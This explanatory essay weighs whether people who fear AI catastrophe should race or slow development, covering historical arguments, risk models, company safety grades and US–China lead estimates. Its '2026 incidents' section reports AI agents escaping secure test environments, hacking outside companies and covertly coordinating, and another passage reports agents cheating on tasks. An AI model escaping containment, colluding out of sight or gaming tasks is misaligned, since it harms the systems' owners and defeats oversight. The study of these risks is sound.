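# Racing or restraint: what AI's existential risk implies when limits on development may be unenforceable

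## What is the argument about racing, restraint and existential risk?

The racing argument in AI policy is the claim that people who fear advanced artificial intelligence should build it quickly, because a ban would stop only those careful enough to obey it. They fear an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Their fear is mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) adds that such a system would learn new tasks rapidly, and he excludes tasks like noughts and crosses, which people already do nearly as well as possible.

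Much of the worry is about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims people did not intend and people can no longer stop them. Alignment is the effort to prevent this by making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. This work takes time, and nobody knows how much.

People who worry that AI poses an existential risk can reach opposite conclusions about policy. Some think frontier developers, the companies and state projects building the most capable AI systems of their time, should practise restraint, which means deliberately building AI more slowly than they could or not building some kinds at all. Others think the careful developers among them should go as fast as possible so that nobody worse builds more powerful AI first. The two groups can agree entirely about the danger, and they disagree mostly about what everyone else will do.

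### From Vinge to McGinnis

The argument predates the companies now racing. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years. He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had observed in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. This is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It is one reason a small head start might matter a great deal.

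Vinge counted human extinction among the possible results and did not think anyone could prevent the process that might lead to it. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Laws forbidding such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first. He applied the same reasoning to safety rules built into the machines. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them.

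Yet Vinge concluded from inevitability only that people are "the initiators" and can influence the starting conditions, much as a small disturbance sets off an avalanche. He did not tell careful people to hurry. He proposed more work on amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces, though in the magazine version of the talk, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he admitted that some of these ideas were a little scary too.

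Seven years later Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, responded to the same fear by arguing for restraint. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves and none would need rare materials or large facilities. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 percent risk of human extinction. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant stopping development of the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

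Joy called an arms race over these technologies perhaps the greatest risk, because such a race is very hard to end. He also pointed out that the scientists of 2000, unlike those of the Manhattan Project, faced no implacable enemy and were driven by habit, money and the wish to know. His model for restraint was the United States' unilateral decision to give up developing biological weapons. His explanation for that decision reverses the argument for racing. Inventing the weapons would have taken enormous effort but copying them would have been easy, so a leader who pressed on would have been doing the research for rogue states and terrorists.

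The weak point was verification, or checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it. Joy thought this was difficult but "not an unsolvable" problem. It would need something like the regime for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering commercial laboratories that guard their secrets. Scientists would also have to be willing to take a kind of Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues.

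The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation in a hotel bar had first alarmed Joy, replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He shared Joy's fear and wrote that he often ended up defending him in public against people who thought the dangers technically impossible. But he opposed abandoning whole fields, which he argued would push them underground, where less responsible people, such as terrorists, "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". He also called giving up technological progress economic suicide for companies and nations. He did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build physical objects able to replicate in a natural environment, and he wanted regulators to oversee the rest. He described his disagreement with Joy as one about "granularity", and his position is some way from a case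 for racing.

The philosopher Max More made the full argument in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the Extropy Institute's reply to Joy. More argued that less cautious or less benevolent developers will ignore Kurzweil's narrow limits as well as Joy's broad ones. He concluded that open societies must accelerate, since only those with the most advanced knowledge can defend themselves against attacks and accidents from elsewhere. He put the chance of global relinquishment at "practically zero" and thought partial relinquishment worse than none because it would disarm responsible developers.

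More's second argument was that waiting kills people, because disease and ageing continue during any delay. He called the result a "serial extinction". These deaths are part of background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than AI, which persists while AI development is paused. He also wrote that relinquishment would not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival, given the value he placed on knowledge and progress. Few people who fear extinction will agree, but the rest of his argument does not depend on this claim.

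John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, turned the argument into a government programme. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) wrote that bans on AI research would end up "empowering the worst nations on earth". If the United States gave up AI on its own, he argued, rogue states would have more incentive to develop it. A global agreement would face worse versions of the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, because a bomb needs heavy infrastructure and AI research "can be done in a garage". He also doubted that Joy's oath would work. Many scientists would refuse it because they disagreed with Joy's forecasts, governments would not let their own scientists keep it, and even a willing scientist could not tell in advance which discoveries would advance AI.

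Instead of a ban, McGinnis wanted the government to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm humans. If friendly systems stayed ahead in computing power, they could help find ways to contain unfriendly ones. Panels of scientists would award research grants, on the model of the US National Institutes of Health, and the sums would start small. He admitted that this approach was not guaranteed to succeed.

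McGinnis's assumption that AI could be developed in a garage has aged badly. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, observed in a 2026 essay that frontier AI now depends on large amounts of compute (the chips and computing time used to develop and run AI), and that the chips come from a very specific supply chain. That gives governments something to count and control, which McGinnis assumed they would lack. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute, weakens this control and is much harder to police. So McGinnis may still be right about enforcement, but his conclusion now needs a different argument.

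### The premises

Combined, these texts give an argument with four premises and a conclusion. Each is followed by the title of the later section that bears on it.

1. AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Both camps grant this, and the later questions take it as given.
2. No limit on AI development will bind everyone. ("How far could a limit on AI development be enforced?" and "How did earlier limits on dangerous research hold up?")
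3. The developers left unbound are less careful than the others, or have worse aims. ("Would restraint leave AI to less careful developers?")
4. It matters who arrives first, and the careful are in a position to do so. ("How large is the US lead, and what would slowing down cost it?")
5. So the careful should press on. ("Is racing rational if both sides fear the result?", "What does delay cost?" and "Which policies work when enforcement is partial?")

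The conclusion does not follow quite as easily as it seems to. Suppose that if the careful race, they arrive first, and the chance of catastrophe is *r*. If they support a limit instead, it works with probability *p*, everyone goes slowly, and the chance of catastrophe falls to *s*. If the limit fails, the careless arrive first and the chance is *R*. Racing is then the safer choice only when

*r* < *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *R*.

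More put *p* near zero, and in that case racing is the better choice if the careful are any safer than the careless. But suppose, with invented figures, that *r* is 20 percent, *R* is 30 percent and *s* is 5 percent. The two options are then equally risky when *p* is 40 percent, so a limit with an even chance of working would be better than racing. Advocates of racing therefore have to show that a limit would very probably fail, not just that it might, or that going slowly would add little safety. This calculation is crude, because it counts only catastrophe, treats a partly effective limit as no limit, and makes racing look safer by assuming that the careful win.

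The argument for racing also assumes that careful developers will stay careful. Vinge's remark that competition favours the less constrained machine applies equally to a well-meaning developer in the lead. The section "What have AI companies that accept the argument done?" covers the evidence on this.

Another difficulty is that the phrase "less careful, or have worse aims" joins two different dangers. Kurzweil's terrorists and McGinnis's worst nations are frightening because of what they would do with a technology that works. The other danger is loss of control, which harms everybody, whoever built the system. A dictator who builds a superintelligence and cannot control it has gained nothing. A developer's good intentions do little to prevent this, because prevention depends on skill at alignment and the time to use it. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a well-meaning developer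 does not help by building one first.

Nielsen argues that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage on behalf of Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult. For him, the basic issue is therefore how much power the system gives its user or itself. Someone who shares this view has a reason to care who wins the race even if alignment turns out to be easy. The case for racing is therefore considerably stronger for people who mainly fear bad actors than for people who mainly fear the AI itself.

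### Accepting the risk and doubting it

Many people favour fast AI development without making this argument, because they reject its premise that AI poses an existential risk. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), for example, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, but he still wanted the United States to outpace China. His position doesn't depend on weighing one extinction risk against another, so evidence about enforcement or safety margins would hardly change it.

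Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the danger seriously but still sees a case for speed. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* says he emphasises authoritarian control as an existential threat, particularly if China reaches superintelligence first. The article links this to what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "world in chains", a global totalitarian regime so secure that it ends humanity's potential much as extinction would. On that view, who wins the race is itself an existential matter, so the premise about arriving first matters far more than it did for McGinnis. Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell have also modelled how faster growth might be safer.

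McGinnis falls between the groups. He called the existential fear "overblown" because he thought AI would not inherit the will to power that evolution gave to animals, and he expected that programmers could prevent indifference to human welfare by building human values into AI. But he did not rule out a dangerous AI, which is why he wanted friendly AI to have a head start. If alignment is harder than he supposed, his programme will achieve less than he hoped.

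Informed people disagree sharply about the first premise. Nielsen suspects that expert training has a lot to do with this, since it gives a physicist or a chemist a feeling for how much destructive potential is hidden in matter, and an economist a better feeling for scarcity. He grants that it is reasonable to ask for a detailed account of how superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, but any route people can describe in detail today is one they did not need superintelligence to find.

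Carlsmith suggests that people who doubt the risk ask themselves what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds, then sets their view aside. He is blunter with those who accept the risk but oppose restraint. He writes that in any scenario where humanity survives only by slowing down, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". An advocate of racing could answer that a failed slowdown wouldn't save humanity either. Carlsmith concedes much of this. He thinks some forms of restraint could do net harm by concentrating power or ceding ground to authoritarian regimes.

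### Positions and kinds of restraint

The proposed policies range from all-out development to a ban. The slogan of all-out development is the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's "permissionless innovation". Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes this as an approach in which government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but do little more. A careful leader is a developer or group of countries that gets ahead in order to make AI safe, like the "entente" of democracies that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in 2024. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting training or research. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a 2026 letter asking for the ability to do this, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under a conditional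 treaty, each state would limit its AI development for as long as its rivals verifiably did the same. A ban would impose a moratorium, an agreed or legal halt to a defined kind of AI development, with no promised end date.

A ban could cover only some kinds of AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would give up only systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and would keep building "tool AI". Katja Grace's essay for the research group AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes several forms restraint could take, including a general slowdown (for example, because funding declines), a shift of people and money away from riskier projects, and a halt to one category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety.

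Carlsmith classifies restraint by who slows down. Individual restraint is what one developer or country can do alone. Its classic form is "burning a lead", in which a leading developer spends its head start on safety work without falling behind. A company eight months ahead of its nearest rival can spend at most eight months this way. The argument for racing hardly counts against this kind of restraint, and can even support it, since a developer has to build a lead before burning it. But when everyone is racing, even if only to gain a lead they can burn later, the leads may be short.

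The other individual form of restraint is dropping out, where a developer slows or stops even though it will fall behind. Carlsmith lists several motives. For example, a developer may refuse to be the one who destroys humanity even if someone else will, or may want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. A developer that drops out can still do safety research and give it away. But those still in the race pose the same danger as before, and the racing argument applies directly to this case.

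Collective restraint is meant to deal with developers who would keep racing after others stopped. Within one country, the law can restrain them. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this, because states exist partly to get private actors to coordinate when they otherwise would not. He would require AI companies to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified it. But domestic law does not bind foreign rivals, and there is no world government to do so.

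Carlsmith describes a spectrum of ways to limit AI development across countries, from voluntary to coercive. At the voluntary end, every state joins a treaty, with inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. At the coercive end, one country gains enough power to impose limits on the rest. Intermediate options include export controls, the threat of sabotage, and a coalition that includes either the United States or China and pressures the other. This range matters for the premise that no limit will bind everyone, because More and McGinnis mostly had voluntary agreement in mind, and a coalition prepared to use force could bind some of the states that would never sign a treaty. Such a coalition would also increase the risk of war between great powers, which Carlsmith counts as a possible danger to humanity's whole future in its own right.

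He also doubts that restraint should take the form of a single long pause. He prefers a regime that would apply at every new level of capability, with set standards for when development may go ahead. Regulators could relax those standards if unapproved projects began to catch up.

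## Would restraint leave AI to less careful developers?

A limit on AI development slows only the developers who respond to it, and the racing argument assumes these are the careful ones. Whether that is true depends on the kind of limit. A law binds every company wherever a government enforces it, whatever its managers think about existential risk. A professional norm works on people who want the respect of their colleagues. Public criticism works best on companies whose leaders or staff already partly agree with the critics, so it is especially likely to slow careful developers without slowing the rest.

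### How the lead changes hands

In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander imagined what would happen if people who worry about AI shamed AI companies the way environmentalists shame oil companies. He thought the campaign would do most harm to the companies "most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their leaders might have second thoughts, or their employees might grumble and quit. The lead would then pass to companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044. American regulation could slow Facebook too, but not China, so he added China in 2048 as a third option.

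A company that slows down can lose its lead quickly because talent, money and customers reinforce one another. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems leave a company that has stopped building them. Customers buy the better model, and their payments help to buy the chips for the next one. Investors take both into account. A company that slows down by six months may therefore fall behind by more than six months. *What if we just didn't build AGI* says that to companies that see trillions of dollars in potential value, pausing for alignment research "looks like economic suicide". Not all of these losses help less careful developers, though, since someone who resigns over safety is unlikely to join a company that does less safety work.

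A badly written law can also restrict only the more careful developers. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made this point in reply to Katja Grace's essay on slowing down AI. Suppose the public demands limits on how much compute companies can use if they are building AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). The limits might bind the companies that talk about AGI and employ safety teams for it. A company that dismisses the idea of AGI could say it was just building powerful tools, and carry on. Shah's example supports defining a limit by something measurable, like the amount of compute, rather than by how a company describes itself.

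He also worried about what people in the field call an overhang. Chips and methods keep improving while careful developers hold back, so whoever eventually goes ahead can make a larger and more sudden jump. This would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. This concern applies most clearly to limits that stop the training of large models but not chip production or algorithmic progress.

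Regulation could also favour careful developers. Alexander considered rules that would let only three big technology companies research AGI, and require them to go slowly. Large drug companies already cope easily with heavy regulation that smaller competitors struggle to meet. He disliked the idea as "a sort-of-libertarian" but was willing to accept it if safety required it. Such rules would keep careless newcomers out of the domestic race, but they would also protect an oligopoly. They would do nothing about China, which Alexander called the biggest problem. He thought an agreement with China sounded really hard, but when people working on AI policy asked him whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded the point.

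### Katja Grace's replies

Grace responded directly to Alexander's post four months later in an essay for AI Impacts. A limit that slows some developers has finite benefits and drawbacks, and both can be estimated. Grace suspected that people who think about AI risk instead tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they consider a regulation worthless if it doesn't stop every dangerous project.

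Her most useful reply to the selection argument is that one developer's safety research can make another developer safer. She built a spreadsheet model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. More work on capabilities raises a developer's chance of arriving first, and a fraction of each one's safety work also benefits the other. She then chose settings that sound like a case for racing:

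- Unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future.
- The opponent puts everything into capabilities, and has a 5 percent chance of spoiling even a future with aligned AI.
- Moving from no safety work to full safety work cuts a developer's own chance of arriving first from 50 percent to zero.
- Half of its safety work carries over to the opponent.

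In this model, the developer still does best by putting everything into safety. It is then certain to lose, but the winner is halfway to full safety, and that is worth more than an even chance of winning with no safety. Grace wrote that her models "probably aren't very good" and that small changes to the settings can reverse the answer. The obvious assumption to question is that half the safety work carries over, since a rival has to read the research, believe it and pay to apply it.

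Grace also objected to the "we" in sentences like "if we slow down, the other side might win". The speaker usually means the United States or the AI safety community, but others can act too. If the United States would accept mutual limits but fears China would ignore them, China is very well placed to propose them. A strategy might be worth explaining to a Chinese official even if it is useless to an American company.

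She thought much of the necessary coordination could happen without a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because it harms the person who eats it. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill its builders, good information might be enough to stop most of them. This comparison seems too hopeful, because each slightly better model is usually worth having and nobody knows which one will be fatal. A single capable developer who doubts the danger could also undo everyone else's restraint, and Carlsmith points out that such a developer may rush forward no matter what the others do.

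Alexander had also worried about alienating allies. AI companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and they might stop if faced with a hostile campaign. Grace replied that many AI researchers were worried themselves. The median researcher surveyed at the time put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, so asking the field to be careful hardly betrayed it. She granted that companies might retaliate, but thought people should describe this as a risk of punishment, without suggesting that caution was disloyal.

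She thinks even a delay of a year or two could be worth a lot. Safety research and policy work would continue, relations between governments might improve, and the public might change its mind as quickly as it did about Covid in February 2020. She added that regulators don't need to understand AI well to slow it, because ignorant regulation slows things down every day. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Shah's objection, which is about whom the regulation would slow.

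### A worked example

Suppose that only two developers could build superintelligence. If the careful one gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and if the reckless one does, it is 40 percent. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Without restraint, the careful developer has an 80 percent chance of being first, so the total risk is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%.

Now suppose that a norm slows only the careful developer, and its chance of being first falls to 40 percent. The total risk becomes

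0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%.

These numbers illustrate the selection argument. If restraint only changes which developer is likely to win, it adds eight percentage points of risk. But slowing the leader would probably also delay superintelligence, whoever builds it, and give safety researchers more time. If their work in that time cuts both developers' risks by a quarter, the total risk returns to 24 percent, and any larger cut makes restraint the safer choice.

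The answer changes quickly as the developers become more alike. Throughout the table below, the reckless developer's risk is 40 percent and restraint cuts the careful developer's chance of being first from 80 to 40 percent.

| Careful developer's risk | Total risk without restraint | Total risk with restraint, before any safety gain | Cut in both risks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 32% | 25% |
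| 30% | 32% | 36% | 11% |
| 35% | 36% | 38% | 5% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | none |

The last column depends only on the ratio between the two risks. If they were 10 and 20 percent instead of 20 and 40, restraint would still need to cut them by a quarter. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still reach the same answer about selection.

If the reckless developer ignores all the new safety research, restraint can't lower the total risk in the first row. The reckless developer alone then contributes 0.6 × 40%, or 24 percent, so even a perfectly safe careful developer would only bring the total back to where it started. When the careful developer's risk is 35 percent, restraint can still lower the total without the reckless developer using the research, but the careful developer has to reduce its own risk to 30 percent. Grace's assumption about shared safety work therefore matters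 a great deal to anyone who thinks the gap between developers is large.

A fall from 80 to 40 percent is also a heavy penalty, more like the effect of a long unilateral pause than of a testing requirement. Alexander later argued that safety regulation would not make the United States fall behind China. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* reports his estimate that regulation would add at most 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, and replies that friction slows companies by more than its direct cost. But if a rule lowered the careful developer's chance of being first only from 80 to 78 percent, cutting both risks by less than 2 percent would make up for it, even with the large gap in the first row.

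### How different are the developers?

Nobody can measure the two risks directly. In the broadest comparison of safety practices, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The last column shows the grade for existential safety, one of the six areas they assessed.

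| Company | Home | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain (US-owned) | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
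| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades support part of the selection argument. The three highest-graded companies are American or American-owned, and every Chinese company scored well below them. If Anthropic alone stopped, the average level of care among the remaining developers would fall.

But a company's nationality is a poor predictor of how careful it is. xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba, and the gap between Anthropic and xAI, 2.01 points, is almost twice the gap between the average American-owned company (1.78) and the average Chinese one (0.74). Criticism might slow Anthropic but not xAI, which is the outcome Alexander feared, whereas an American law would slow both.

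None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Its reviewers complained that leaving existential safety to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". The criticism is fair, but a company that does what its government tells it would be less of an obstacle to a treaty than a defiant one, because an agreement between governments could restrain it.

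The final column of the table counts more heavily against the racing argument. The best companies got a D+ on loss of control, the danger that most concerns people who expect extinction. The panel judged even the constructive attempts to address it "entirely inadequate". Nobody knows how to convert grades into probabilities, so a D+ and an F could still represent quite different chances of catastrophe. But if no company has a method that works, the ratio between their risks of losing control is probably closer to the bottom of the range in the worked example than to the top.

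The index rewards companies for publishing documents and answering surveys, which even a careless company could do. The Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models, so it isn't a neutral party, although the outside panel set the grades.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. The research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four American models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while xAI's and Google's did not. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* compared families of models over a year. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed at low risk throughout. The Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen had early spikes in several kinds of misuse risk, which then declined, while xAI's Grok showed a sharp increase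 in loss-of-control risk. A large part of the difference in these results is again between American developers.

Companies that the index rates as similar also differ widely, as do models from the same company. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security firm Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat to complete ordinary work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, though the two came out within a week of each other. A company's reputation for care is evidently a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. Cheating on a task is far less serious than seizing power, but it is a small example of a system pursuing something its developers didn't intend.

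The clearest evidence for the racing side concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that these did worst in tests of how models behave as agents. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced them and that researchers say this is narrowing its capability gap with the United States. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release or make users keep its safeguards. If restraint in the United States put developers who publish their weights in the lead, people with bad intentions would gain access to more capable systems, however careful those developers were. How soon that could happen depends on the size of the American lead, which the next section covers.

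### The 2026 incidents

Soon after the index's evidence cutoff, models from all four of its highest-ranked companies broke into outside computer systems. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, reported that an AI system acting on its own had attacked its computers. Within days OpenAI admitted that the attack had come from its own models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The models had escaped from a supposedly secure internal environment. In August, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) described in *AISN #79* new evidence that OpenAI's agents had covertly communicated and cooperated before the attack. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent it from happening again.

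Hiscott and colleagues recount that Anthropic's agents had hacked into companies too, after reaching the internet from internal environments that were also supposed to be secure. Meta and Google then confirmed similar events. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

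A company that tests and publishes less will report fewer incidents, so these incidents don't show that the four companies are more dangerous than the rest. They do make it harder to assign a low risk to careful developers. If they raise the risk estimate for careful companies more than for reckless ones, the gap between the two narrows, and restraint needs to achieve less to be worthwhile. If they raise both estimates in proportion, the calculation doesn't change.

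They also suggest that extra time would be useful. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on test environments that turned out not to be secure, and people in less of a hurry have a better chance of finding such a weakness before a model does. Researchers complained more broadly to NPR that the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable and autonomous systems, and that safety was falling behind (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the four companies had by then weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, so a developer that is careful now may not be as careful by the end of the race.

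### "Someone else will do it"

Building dangerous AI might be wrong even if refusing to build it wouldn't stop it from being built. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. People who use the excuse may mean that their own contribution is too small to matter, or that somebody else would do the same thing if they didn't. Glover thought these claims needed different answers.

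To answer the claim about small contributions, Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who descend on a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The following week they feel guilty about doing it again, so each bandit takes one baked bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet by the end all the lunches are gone. Under what he called the principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer at a frontier developer can't escape responsibility by pointing to thousands of colleagues.

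The claim that someone else would step in is harder to dismiss. If a replacement would do exactly the same thing at the same time, refusing prevents nothing, and Glover had limited sympathy for people whose only aim was to avoid doing wrong themselves. But he thought refusing could still make a difference through side effects, such as the example it set for others.

In AI, the excuse that someone else will build the technology anyway is seldom literally true. In Alexander's example, Facebook arrives four years after OpenAI, so OpenAI's decision makes a difference of four years. Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates and that the real gap might be thirty years, long enough for a revolution in alignment. The excuse is also partly self-fulfilling, because each company is the "someone else" its rivals cite.

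People who argue for racing go further than Glover's excuse, because they claim that refusing would make things worse. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job in a weapons laboratory or leave it to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this answer gave no proper weight to George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and the commitments that matter most to him.

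George has an advantage over an AI company because he can do the job slowly. A developer that wants to remain at the frontier has to keep up, which puts pressure on everyone else. Carlsmith lists easing this pressure, if only slightly, among the reasons for dropping out of the race. He adds that dropping out would probably also free resources for shared safety research.

In the worked example, if the careful developer dropped out completely, the reckless one would be certain to be first, and the total risk would rise from 24 to 40 percent. To offset that increase, the shared research and any extra time would have to cut the reckless developer's risk by 40 percent, to 24 percent. If the careful developer's own risk were 35 percent, a cut of 10 percent would be enough. A company that justifies staying by saying "someone else will do it" therefore needs good reason to believe that the other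 developer is much riskier.

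## How large is the US lead, and what would slowing down cost it?

The United States leads China by months in the capability of its models and by years in compute, but it may not be ahead in using AI across its economy and armed forces. A slowdown would affect its position in each area differently, so anyone estimating what the US would lose has to consider them separately.

### Model capability

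Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one capability index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

More recent estimates are similar or shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match the earlier scores of the best proprietary models. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally put the US lead over China at around six months. Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November.

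Gaps in test scores vary much more. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. Then the testing company Artificial Analysis made its index harder, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. On the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28 percent lower. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one. The Chinese columnist 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, thought the change to the index was reasonable and suspected that older tests had hidden part of the gap.

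When the leaders are improving quickly, a model only three months behind can score far below them, so a lead of a given number of months is worth more. The measured length of the lead also depends on the method. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so there is rarely an American model with the same score as the Chinese one. Picking the nearest American model above or below it makes the gap too short or too long, so scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' results. Six months is a fair central figure, but it covers only released models.

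### Compute

Compute is the clearest American advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a report for the research group Forethought, puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about nine to one, and Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of compute capacity at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, or about 6.4 to 1.

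Current production favours the United States even more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, under which Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

If China's compute tripled every year, it would reach the present American level in two years, since 3 × 3 = 9. If it doubled every year, it would take a little over three. In this sense the US lead is one of years, although American compute would keep growing in the meantime.

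The lead may be easier to extend now than later. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and argue that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in it.

### Use

Nobody has a comparable figure for how widely each country uses AI, and the evidence is patchy. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports survey results favourable to China on AI in the physical world, including robotics and manufacturing. Data centres in the United States used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and those in China used about 140, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*. This gap is far smaller than the one in AI compute, but much of the electricity was used for ordinary computing rather than AI.

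China's government has made using AI its priority. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming at AGI. The armed forces have also long wanted AI. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander calls this strategy "fast follow". China accepts having models a year or two behind, and hopes to make up for the lag by putting them into robots, drones and missile targeting. He adds that Chinese leaders would not be so relaxed about being behind if they believed in superintelligence.

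### The price of safety rules

Alexander's estimate that safety rules would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training comes from a short calculation. The laws under discussion in 2025 mainly required large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. He guessed that two nonprofits doing similar testing had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, about a tenth of a percent of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train the next large model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the real cost about ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for possible later rules requiring outside audits and chips that report their location.

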